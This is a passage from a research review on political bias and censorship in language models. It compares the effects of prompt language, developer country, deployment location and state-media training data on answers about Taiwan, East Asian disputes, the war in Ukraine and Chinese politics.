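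A reply that accurately attributes the "One China principle" to Beijing would fail under these rules as written. A reply that describes Taiwan's elected government but calls its sovereignty disputed could pass or fail. The score therefore measures agreement with one side's view of Taiwan as well as accuracy, though some questions, such as who the president is, have factual answers.

| Change with the language | Models, with passes out of ten in Chinese and in English |
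|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2 (10, 10), Llama 3.3 (9, 9), Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 (0, 0) |
| One more pass in English | Gemini 3 Pro (9, 10), Gemini 2.0 Flash (6, 7), Grok 3 (5, 6), MiniMax M2 (5, 6) |
| Two more passes in English | GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 (8, 10), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (6, 8) |
| One more pass in Chinese | Mistral Large 3 (4, 3), Qwen 2.5 (3, 2), Kimi K2.5 (2, 1) |
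| Two more passes in Chinese | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (10, 8) |
| Four more passes in Chinese | DeepSeek Chat (5, 1) |

Ko writes that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias, but the published scores differ between languages for only 12. For seven of those, the difference is a single question, which may be due to chance because replies vary.

Only DeepSeek Chat's gap passed the study's significance test, with a p-value of 0.046, and even that result is doubtful. The test counts only questions where the result changed with the language. DeepSeek Chat had four, and it passed all four in Chinese and failed them in English. The test uses an approximation meant for larger samples. An exact calculation gives a p-value of 0.125, the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way.

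The developer's country made a much larger difference. The ten American models averaged 8.1 passes in Chinese and 8.8 in English, while the six Chinese models averaged 2.5 and 1.7. MiniMax M2, the best Chinese model, only equalled Grok 3, the weakest American one. Models can score zero for different reasons. DeepSeek R1 recited Beijing's position, whereas Qwen3 Max recited it in some replies and returned errors in others, including when asked about the date of Taiwan's National Day.

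Ko suggests that three Chinese models did worse in English because their developers tuned them to promote Beijing's view abroad, but acknowledges that this is speculative. A simpler explanation may be that the Chinese questions used traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong but not in mainland China, and so led the models to draw on what they had learned from Taiwanese text. Ko did not test simplified characters. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four models, offers some evidence that the script matters. In that audit, DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping more favourably than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese.

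### Korea, China and Japan

*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) compared models from the countries involved in four East Asian disputes. The first is over whether Goguryeo, an ancient kingdom that covered northern Korea and much of Manchuria, belongs to Korean or Chinese history. The second is over the Dokdo/Takeshima islands, and the third is over the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The fourth is about the "comfort women", Korean women whom Japan's military forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War.

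The researchers asked about each dispute in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, and in four formats: an open question, a request to judge the matter as a historian, a true-or-false statement, and a choice between two countries. This gave 64 questions for each of five models. People graded the replies because a model acting as judge might have had national biases of its own.

In a count of the published answers, 59 of 80 replies to the open questions took neither side, compared with 13 of 80 when the models had to choose between two countries. Replies that took neither side include refusals and irrelevant answers as well as balanced ones. The answers about Goguryeo are an example of this difference.

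| Model | Developer country | Open question | Choice between South Korea and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bllossom | South Korea | Neither side | South Korea in all four languages |
| Qwen1.5 | China | South Korea in Japanese, otherwise neither side | China in Korean and Chinese, South Korea in Japanese, neither in English |
| Rakuten | Japan | Neither side | South Korea in Japanese and English, otherwise neither |
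| Llama 3 | US | Neither side | South Korea in all four languages |
| GPT-4 | US | Neither side | China in Chinese, otherwise South Korea |

When models had to choose a country in the dispute over Goguryeo, their answers reflected national positions. Bllossom always chose South Korea, and Qwen1.5 was the only model to choose China in more than one language. But Llama 3, which comes from a country with no claim to Goguryeo, also chose South Korea every time.

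The three disputes that involve Korea give a better idea of how much a developer's country affects a model's answers. When open questions are excluded, Bllossom took Korea's side in 29 of 36 replies, while Llama 3 and GPT-4 each did so in 22. Siding with Korea isn't always a sign of bias. In 1993, the Japanese government itself acknowledged that its military had been involved in the "comfort women" system and that many of the women had been recruited against their will.

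By contrast, when asked to choose, the Japanese model Rakuten assigned the Senkaku Islands to China rather than Japan in three of the four languages, including Japanese.

Llama 3's answers suggest that a forced choice does not reveal what a model believes. In Korean, Chinese and Japanese, it marked as true the statement that Goguryeo's heritage belongs to China, but then chose South Korea in the same three languages. A small model that tends to answer "true" would produce this contradiction without having any view of Goguryeo. The open replies, which are closer to what most users would get, were mostly neutral.

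### Rival accounts of the same event

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tests how models judge competing accounts of 109 events. Each event comes from a conflict between two of four powers: the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. The model received a neutral description of the event and two short, unlabelled accounts, one from each country's viewpoint. It then had to say which account was correct, or that both were wrong or equally correct.

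GigaChat-Max, from Russia's Sberbank, chose the American account for 64% of the 25 events involving both the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet account for 28%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American account for 76%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 for 52%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick called the two accounts equally correct about half the time. An American slant among the researchers probably doesn't explain these results, because they work mainly at Russian institutions and one is at Sberbank's AI unit.

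The wording of the accounts may explain part of the result. In the published example, about the Greek Civil War, the American account plainly says that the United States helped the Greek government resist communism. The Soviet account never names the United States and refers vaguely to "certain Western powers". A model might choose the American account simply because it is clearer.

Labeling each account with its country of origin had mixed effects. With labels, GigaChat chose the American account over the Chinese one for only 14% of events, down from 71%, and usually called the two equally correct. But it chose the American account over the Soviet one slightly more often than before, for 72% of events. When the researchers told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose China's account of at least nine in ten US–China events, so these preferences are easy to override.

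Salnikov and colleagues also translated the test into Russian, French and simplified Chinese and concluded that the language had little effect. That conclusion may be too strong, because GPT-4o-mini chose the American account for 11 of the 14 US–China events in English but only eight in Chinese. A difference of three events is too small to establish or rule out an effect of language.

### The war in Ukraine

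In January 2026, Policy Genome, a project founded by the Ukrainian policy analyst Ihor Samokhodskyi, published an EU-funded test of six chatbots. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) describes putting seven questions about Russian disinformation to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Yandex's assistant Alice, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions included who provoked the war, whether Ukraine had staged the killings at Bucha and whether it had housed secret bioweapons laboratories. Two evaluators scored the 126 replies, according to the Lithuanian news outlet Respublica.

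In Russian, Alice endorsed Kremlin claims in six of its seven replies (86%) and refused none of the questions. In English, it refused six of the seven (86%). If these questions stand for a larger set, the true rate behind each 86% could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The evidence that refusals differed by language is much stronger. If language had no effect on refusals, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 200 tries. Nilsson-Julien reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that Alice mostly refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers in Ukrainian.

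Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice's response when he asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice correctly replied that Russian forces were responsible, then replaced the answer with a refusal a few seconds later. DeepSeek's app has deleted answers about Tiananmen in the same way. A service filter probably caused both.

Samokhodskyi, in *I tested Russia's AI*, concludes that the system "knows the truth" and that its makers programmed it to hide that truth. The recording supports this for one reply in English but doesn't explain the six replies in Russian, which no filter removed. Those could come from the model's training, from Yandex's instructions or from web pages that the assistant looked up. The project's method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, is more careful and states that the goal is "not to prove intent or infer causality".

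Yandex's director for AI development, Alexander Krainov, had earlier said that avoiding an answer was the best the company could do, because bad answers would probably get the assistant banned. He mentioned the criminal law on false information about the army, Respublica reports. The Ghent audit of political figures found that YandexGPT refused more often in Russian than in any other language. Alice readily answered in Russian in 2026, which may reflect a change of policy, though the two audits tested different products with different questions. Respublica also reports that Alice later came first in a Russian state academy's ranking of "commitment to ideological sovereignty".

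According to Samokhodskyi's op-ed, all of DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were accurate. In Russian, two of its seven replies (29%) used Kremlin terms, calling Ukraine's 2014 revolution a "coup" and the invasion a "special military operation". Two replies are weak evidence of the "Russian mode" described in the op-ed. If language had no effect, two such replies among the 21 across all three languages would both be in Russian about one time in ten.

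A reply can also be poor without using Kremlin terms. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* quotes a DeepSeek reply about Bucha that opens by mentioning international concern, "reports and images of civilian casualties" and calls for investigations. These opening paragraphs contain no false claim, but they don't say who killed the civilians. The agency's government regards both Russia and China as threats, but readers can judge the quoted text for themselves.

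The Western chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright. Each presented clear facts as a matter of perspective in one to four of its 21 replies (5% to 19%). Grok, for example, replied that who provoked the conflict depends on one's perspective.

This example is less clear-cut than the one about Bucha because the word "provoked" mixes the factual question of who invaded with the question of why the Russian government decided to invade, which is partly a matter of interpretation. A good answer can discuss NATO's expansion and still say plainly that Russia started the war.

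A much larger test found only small differences between developer countries. For *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua and its partner OpenBabylon asked 27 downloadable models 2,803 questions, each with four possible answers ranging from pro-Ukrainian to pro-Russian. Chinese models chose pro-Ukrainian answers 22.1% of the time and American models 25.4%, according to Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine*. Canadian models had the highest share, 30.8%. All the questions were in English, so the test would have missed any shift like the one Samokhodskyi saw in Russian.

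The language of a prompt can change a model's analysis even when the source material stays the same. Smirnov (2026) gave a language model a document from Ukrainian civil society groups and asked for a political analysis, using equivalent prompts in Russian and Ukrainian. The Russian analysis described the groups as illegitimate elites who were undermining democratic mandates, a common theme in Russian state discourse. The Ukrainian analysis reached different conclusions. The test used only one document, but the model received it with both prompts, so missing information can't explain the difference.

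### Whether language or developer country matters more

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of the two effects. The study combined 60 political issues from American and Chinese news, half about each country, with realistic writing tasks, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. Each of four models answered 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each reply as a refusal or as one of five positions, from entirely favourable to entirely critical. Its labels matched human ones about equally well in both languages, so a tendency to grade Chinese text differently is unlikely to explain the results.

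The researchers compared the effects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of replies have the same mix of positions and grows as the mixes differ. Switching the language gave an average divergence of 0.0663, while switching between American and Chinese models gave 0.0559.

Language had a larger effect overall than the developer's country, by about a fifth. It mattered especially for issues about China, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance. The developer's country mattered more for many American issues, including US influence in Latin America, so a list with more American issues could have reversed the overall ranking.

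Pan and Xu, by contrast, found that refusals differed much less between languages than between Chinese and American models. Lim and Röttger's figures on China-related issues show that the two findings are compatible.

| Model | Developer country | Entirely favourable replies, English → Chinese | Refusals, English → Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 6.0% → 22.1% | 1.4% → 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | US | 7.0% → 16.7% | 1.5% → 1.6% |
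| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 10.9% → 30.2% | 0.5% → 3.7% |
| Qwen-3 | China | 6.3% → 29.5% | 1.7% → 5.3% |

All four models wrote far more one-sided praise in Chinese, but only the two Chinese models also refused noticeably more often. GPT-4o-mini writing in Chinese was twice as likely to produce an entirely favourable text about China as DeepSeek writing in English. Measuring only refusals would therefore miss the large effect of language on the American models' stance.

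A model's stance and its refusals probably have different origins. Any model that learns from Chinese text can pick up the views common in it, whoever built the model. But a model usually refuses only if its developer has trained it to decline or added a filter. American companies have little reason to do this for questions about Chinese politics, so their models' refusal rates stay close to zero in every language.

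The gap between the two studies is partly due to their choice of questions. Pan and Xu mostly asked about people and events that Chinese censors target, while Lim and Röttger's issues include panda diplomacy and electric cars, which no developer needs to block. But the table compares stance and refusals on the same prompts, so the choice of questions can't fully explain the gap.

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, including the territorial disputes over Crimea, Kashmir, the Kuril Islands and the Aegean islands. Changing the language of the questions shifted the answers more than rewording the questions or giving the models counterarguments. Models tended to favour the side whose language the researchers used.

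The developer's country still mattered for one model. When asked directly in English, DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China, which covered minority rights, Xinjiang, Tibet, the South China Sea and artificial islands. No other model did so on more than two. The prompts about territory usually named two countries to choose from, so the results probably overstate how often these models would take a side in an ordinary conversation.

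Alali and colleagues tested models on disputes between Turkey and Greece, India and Pakistan, and Japan and Russia, but included no model from any of those six countries. When asked directly in English, the answers from all nine models favoured Greece's position in the Aegean. It is unknown whether a Turkish-built model would do the same in Turkish or in Greek.

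## Experiments that change one feature of the request

Chinese and American models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show why one group refuses more often. Testing more models doesn't solve this, because most Chinese models differ from most American ones in the same ways.

Researchers can avoid the problem by giving the same model two versions of a request that differ in a single element, such as the name of a city. The model's general tendency to refuse affects both versions, so a consistent difference in refusals must come from the changed element. The comparison doesn't show how the model became sensitive to that element.

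### What Chinese censors delete

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published an experiment of this kind, testing whether Chinese models refuse the same things that Chinese censors delete. Their predictions come from research on social media. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese services before censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. Censors targeted posts connected with collective action, such as protests, whether the posts supported the government or attacked it. Posts that criticized the state and its leaders, even harshly, were no more likely to disappear than others.

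King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, then tested this theory by submitting 1,200 posts of their own to 100 Chinese social media sites. Posts about a current collective action event, such as a village protest over farmland, were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other political news. Whether a post criticised or supported the government made almost no difference. Censors also did not target posts about collective action outside mainland China.

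According to the theory, criticism helps China's leaders by revealing which local officials are making people angry, while a crowd on the street threatens them. The definition of collective action also covers people who organised protests in the past. One of the four test events was an album by the artist Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment. A question about a student leader of 1989 could fall into the same category, even though answering it would not organise a protest.

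Scholars still argue about how much the theory explains. *Dilemma of criticism* contrasts it with research suggesting that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) re-examined the 2013 finding.

### The same request in China and abroad

Liu and colleagues wrote 216 political requests from "an ordinary citizen" about 18 policies, including minimum wages, pension reform and permits for public assemblies. The requests differ in location, in whether the user supports or opposes the policy, and in collective-action potential, which is how far they help people organise together rather than voice an opinion. For example, one request asks for help organising a peaceful and lawful strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan against the Chinese government's minimum-wage policy. Another version names Lyon, Marseille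 and the French government, and a third uses two invented towns. Versions with low collective-action potential ask only for help with research and writing that the user will do alone.

These are requests for help with lawful political activity, not questions about history, so the refusal rates don't measure how often a model would refuse to describe a massacre.

The team tested four Chinese models, four American ones and two small open-weight models, one from each country. Two AI reviewers graded the replies, and people who checked a sample of 480 largely agreed with their grades. A reply that only points the user to official channels counts as a refusal, so the refusal figures include some deflections.

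| Requests in English | Refused by the four Chinese models | Refused by the four American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Working alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Changing a request's setting from a foreign country to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. The models refused requests set in invented towns at nearly the same rate as those set in foreign cities, so naming a place doesn't by itself explain the increase. Kimi, for example, offered a practical framework for organising a petition in Canada. For a petition in China, Kimi's response said that citizens may express their opinions in accordance with the law and pointed the user to official channels.

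However, changing the city also changes the risk to the user. Organising a strike can lead to arrest in Guangzhou but is an ordinary part of politics in Lyon. A developer might train its model to decline requests that could endanger the user, or the model might treat the claim that the strike is "lawful" as implausible in China.

This could explain the American results. The published percentages imply that the American models refused 67 of 864 requests, and that at least 64 of the 67 were for help organising people in China. The models therefore refused about 44% of such requests and almost no others.

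Concern for the user explains the Chinese results less well. The four Chinese models refused 248 of the 288 requests set in China. Even if they refused all 144 requests that involved organising, they also refused at least 104 of the other 144 (72%), which were for research and writing that the user would do alone. Because they refused all but 40 requests, they must have refused at least 32 of the 72 (44%) that asked for help with writing in support of a Chinese policy, although a citizen who praises a pension reform runs little risk.

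Requests for research and writing are also the most similar to history questions. The high refusal rate suggests that a Chinese setting may be enough to make a model refuse a sensitive historical question, even if the user has no plans to protest. But the users in this experiment wanted to publish an opinion about a current policy, and a model could respond differently to someone who only wants to know what happened in 1989.

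### Organising and voicing an opinion

The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests that involved organising, compared with 32.6% of those that did not. The rate rose both for requests that backed a policy, from 23.6% to 53.7%, and for requests that opposed one, from 41.7% to 65.7%. If the models refused only requests that criticised the government, they would not refuse to help with a rally in its favour, so this result supports the collective-action theory.

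The models' refusals do not exactly match censors' behaviour. King and colleagues found that criticism made almost no difference to censors, whereas opposing the government raised the models' refusal rate by 15 percentage points. The 41.7% figure is for opposition without any organising, which the theory predicts censors would mostly tolerate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models differ because developers, unlike officials, gain nothing from criticism and risk penalties for allowing it.

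The averages also hide large differences between companies.

| Chinese model | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad | Effect of organising, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 |

All four models refused much more often when the request was set in China. Whether the request involved organising made a difference mainly for Doubao and Qwen, and none for DeepSeek. DeepSeek refused nine in ten requests set in China, so it must have refused most of them whether or not they involved organising. Even a model that refuses often may respond differently when a request it has declined is reworded.

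The researchers added 12 requests about harmless community events, such as tree planting and a book drive, to check whether the models avoid organising of any kind. Organising raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 8 points in these requests, or a net two replies in 24. Political organising therefore seems to matter more, but the evidence is not firm. The difference between the political and harmless requests has a p-value of 0.037 in one test and 0.26 in another that accounts for there being only four models.

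Liu and colleagues tested whether models refuse harmless opinions because they can't tell them apart from calls to organise. They gave the same requests to the Chinese models in Chinese and asked only whether each one involved organising people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the political requests that involved no organising, but they had refused about a fifth of these correctly labelled requests in the main experiment. These three models can therefore recognise the distinction, but their refusals don't consistently follow it.

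The labelling task was fairly easy, because users state outright in the requests whether they will recruit others or work alone. The results rule out inability to tell these requests apart as the main explanation, but not an accidental side effect of training, so they don't show that the developers chose to block harmless opinions. Doubao's results are inconclusive because it often refused even to label the requests. Of its 62 refusals, 61 were for requests about political organising in China.

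### What changes when the request is in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment in Chinese. Organising had nearly the same effect as in English (about 29 points). The effect of a Chinese setting, however, fell from 62 points to about 18.

Part of the reason is that the models avoided requests differently in Chinese. Of the Chinese models' replies to political requests, 23% in Chinese were deflections or heavily qualified answers that the researchers had not counted as refusals, compared with about 2% in English. Counting these replies as failures to help raises the effect of a Chinese setting to 32 points, which recovers about a third of the drop. The grading of the Chinese replies was preliminary, but human checks are unlikely to eliminate such a large gap.

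As in Lim and Röttger's test, the language of a prompt can change what models say without raising refusals. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* reports that prompting in Chinese led to a 3-to-26-point increase in framing that matched the Chinese state's in nine Chinese and foreign models, while the overall refusal rate fell slightly.

A prompt in Chinese may also suggest that the user is in China, whichever city it names. That could make the named city matter less, though Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

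### Telling a model where it is deployed

Vals AI tested a related idea, that models use the language of a question to infer which country's perspective to answer from. It kept the questions the same but added a system prompt saying the model was deployed inside a company. The prompt either placed the company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan, or gave no location. The version with no location is a useful control because mentioning a company could itself make a model more cautious.

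Ozerov reports that some models gave answers more favourable to China when the operator stated, in one line, that the company was in mainland China rather than the United States. The models' weights were the same in both cases.

The test measured how favourable the answers were to China, and its scoring can group refusals with answers that support the official position, so it doesn't show whether the stated location also changes how often models refuse. It also doesn't show that every operator could remove a slant this way, because only some of the models responded to the stated location.

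Ozerov also found that answers were slightly more favourable to China in simplified characters than in traditional ones. This fits the suggestion that traditional characters helped Chinese models on Ko's Taiwan questions.

### Political requests and other harmful requests

Chinese models might refuse more political requests only because they refuse more requests of every kind. To test this, Liu and colleagues compared 58 political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The political requests asked for help with abuses of power, such as rigging an election or planning a coup. The non-political ones covered harms such as cybercrime and harassment.

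| Models | Political requests refused | Non-political requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 88.8% | 100.0% |
| Four American models | 64.7% | 94.3% |
| Difference in points | 24.1 | 5.7 |

The gap between the two groups was 18.4 points wider for political requests (24.1 − 5.7). If developer country made no difference, the labels "Chinese" and "American" would be arbitrary and could be assigned to the eight models, four each, in any of 70 ways. The reported p-value of 0.243 means that 17 of these 70 groupings produce a difference at least as large as the real one, so a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

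The result also depends heavily on two American models. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused 20.7% of the political requests and GPT-4o refused 60.3%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused nearly as many as the Chinese models. Without Gemini and GPT-4o, the difference falls from 18.4 points to −0.9 points. The original difference may reflect Google's and OpenAI's choices for two products more than a general trait of American models.

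The Chinese models refused every non-political request, so any extra strictness on those requests couldn't appear in the results. A group of models that was stricter about everything could therefore produce the same pattern. Even a firm result would be weak evidence about how models handle history, because declining to help plan a coup is not political censorship in the usual sense.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with 12 Chinese and 12 American models. It used requests for help gaining power or taking it from others, and control requests that models tend to refuse for other reasons. The gap between the Chinese and American models was wider for requests about power (p = 0.017). This is stronger statistical evidence, but many of the requests concern workplaces and markets, so it doesn't show that Chinese models are especially strict about politics.

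### Swapping the countries

Martorell and colleagues also swapped the nationalities of the user and of the person or group who would lose power. The direction of the bias did not depend on the developer's country. Taken together, the Chinese and American models refused requests to take power away from someone on the American side slightly less often than the reverse, but the rates differed by at most 1.7 points. The models refused requests involving people from China or its allies more often, including in the control set.

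These differences are much smaller than the 62-point effect of moving political activity to China. The two studies used different models and requests, but the contrast suggests that Chinese models' refusals depend much more on whether the political activity takes place in China than on the word "Chinese" alone.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to subjects closer to contested history. It gave seven open-weight models pairs of invented scenarios about invasions, war crimes and genocide, with the attacker and the victim swapped within each pair. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than fictional countries or pairs such as France and Germany. Averaged across the models, treatment was least even for China and Taiwan, closely followed by Russia and Ukraine.

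Sometimes a model rejected the scenario as factually wrong for one country but accepted it for the other. Alibaba's two Qwen3.5 models did this in 22% and 14% of the pairs involving conflict or tension, compared with at most 3% for the other models. The pattern doesn't extend to all Chinese models, since the others included MiniMax-M2.7, which is also Chinese.

Swapping the names in a request can also change how plausible its premise is. A Taiwanese invasion of China is much less plausible than a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and a model might reject it for that reason. Abboud and colleagues found that the Qwen models became more even-handed when told to accept the premise, so plausibility probably accounts for some of the difference in their answers.

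In a question about real history, a researcher can't change the city and keep everything else the same. Soldiers shot demonstrators in Mexico City in 1968, in Gwangju in South Korea in 1980 and in Beijing in 1989, but these events differ in much besides the place. A researcher could change only the city in a question about an invented massacre, but no government would have an official position on it and no censor would have removed accounts of it from the web.

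## Tests of training data, model weights and service filters

Changing one feature of a request can show what makes a model refuse, but not where the refusal comes from. To find the source, researchers have searched training text for state media, trained a model on additional state media, run downloaded weights without the company's software, and recorded what a chatbot's server sends to the browser. Each method examines only part of the process that turns training text into a reply, and most of the evidence concerns Chinese models.

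### State media in the training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. Companies don't publish the text they use to train their commercial models, so an open collection is the nearest substitute. The researchers compared the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX with about 730,000 news articles. Most came from newspapers and followed scripts from the central government, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Two documents counted as a match if they shared so many five-word sequences that human readers would generally suspect copying.

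About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The share was higher among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, ranging from about 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would still collect most of the state's wording from pages that had copied it.

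The matching documents outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for Wikipedia text copied to other sites, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

Commercial models have probably learned from the same material. Waight and colleagues gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models saw the phrases in training, but it doesn't show that the phrases changed any answer.

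### Adding state-scripted news to a model

To test for an effect on answers, the team continued the pre-training of Llama 2, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese text. They trained one version on state-scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media covering similar topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web text that excluded the state articles. They then trained every version to answer questions, using the same English-language data. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version given no extra Chinese text.

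After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the reply more favourable to China's government nearly 80% of the time in Chinese, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets of documents also made replies more favourable, but less so. The unscripted news articles cover similar events in the same language, so neither language nor subject matter can explain the whole effect of the scripted articles.

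The researchers illustrate the size of the change with one question, which they asked in Chinese after each version had received 64,000 documents.

| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Random Chinese web text | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
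| State-scripted news | No, a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy" |

The 80% figure is based only on which of two replies was more favourable, so a slightly warmer phrase counts as much as a reversal. The effect is also probably larger than it would be in commercial training, because the state articles came last, when examples tend to influence the weights more, and Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to offset them.

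The results concern slant, not refusals. State newspapers repeat the official position but are unlikely to contain examples of an assistant declining to answer, so training on them should make a model more likely to repeat that position than to refuse.

### Chinese and English answers from American models

If American models have picked up a slant from Chinese state media, it should show mainly when people ask in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the replies to hide the original language, and had nine research assistants choose the reply in each pair that was more favourable to China. They chose the reply to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

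When a model did the judging instead of people, the share was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the larger gap. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The cause may not be state media alone. Chinese people who write online without a script may also describe their country more warmly than foreigners do in English, and a model would learn from them too. Censorship adds to the effect by removing critics. The New York Times' *China wants to shape what the world's AI knows* describes how a large volume of propaganda drowns out some independent voices and censors remove others. The two-language comparison can't separate the effects of propaganda and censorship. The Llama experiment isolates the effect of propaganda,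 but only in one small model.

The Chinese web alone can't easily explain how Chinese models behave, either. Waight and colleagues also compared DeepSeek's R1 with GPT-4o in the same language, and R1 gave the more favourable reply to 99% of the prompts. DeepSeek and OpenAI can both collect Chinese web text, so DeepSeek must have selected different text, trained the model differently afterwards, or both.

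The team's updated *Model Audit* repeats the comparison with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to China when answering in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a fairly small gap, with the Chinese reply judged more favourable 59% of the time, but only because its English replies were already strongly favourable. In English it called China's political system a "whole-process people's democracy", the Party's own term. A small gap can therefore mean that a model is either even-handed or slanted in both languages.

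### An audit of 37 countries

To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. They tested four OpenAI and Anthropic models with 6,051 prompts about countries, institutions and leaders, in the national language and in English. About 4,900 prompts concerned the 37 countries, and the rest served as checks.

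The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government compared with the answers in English. In the countries with the freest media, the answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the national language were more critical of the government.

This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Turkmen, for example, has far less text online than Swedish, and a model might write blander, politer answers in a language it handles badly. If that explained the correlation, answers in those languages should also be more favorable to foreign countries. The researchers tested this with prompts about the United States and China and found no such pattern. The original correlation also held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the language of comparison.

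The 37 countries include Turkey, India and Vietnam, which most audits leave out. However, the models were all American, and the prompts were about governments and leaders rather than historical events. The results suggest that an American model will be gentler about Turkey's government in Turkish, but they don't show what it would write about the killing of Armenians in 1915.

Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had deliberately targeted chatbots. They believe the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional", a by-product of propaganda meant for human readers. Their methods would probably not reveal intent, since a copied phrase looks the same in the training data whether or not its author meant to influence chatbots. They warn that the results give governments a reason to start targeting chatbots deliberately.

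### Refusals stored in DeepSeek's weights

Naseh and colleagues studied R1 without DeepSeek's service filter. They took 96 sensitive subjects from an archive of articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet, and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any question that one of three American models treated as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 avoided. This left 10,030 questions in English.

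R1 openly refused to answer only 2.7% of these questions. For the other 97.3%, it gave a stock answer that praised China or repeated the official position. In both cases, R1 skipped the written reasoning it normally produces before an answer.

The researchers selected the 10,030 questions because R1 avoided them, so that set can't be used to estimate how often R1 avoids sensitive questions. A separate set of 2,880 questions, 30 on each of 96 subjects, gives a better estimate. R1 avoided every question on 66 of the subjects. Its lowest avoidance rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to the famine of 1959–1961. This fits Pan and Xu's finding that Chinese models answer more freely about the Party's disasters than about its opponents.

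Missing information is an unlikely cause. When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions, R1 avoided 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. If R1 lacked the facts, it should have avoided the most questions in the languages with the least training data, yet it avoided fewer in Farsi than in Chinese. Some drop was likely in any translation because the researchers had picked questions that R1 avoided in English, but that doesn't explain why the rate barely dropped in Chinese. If DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid these questions, and did so mainly in Chinese and English, that would produce this pattern.

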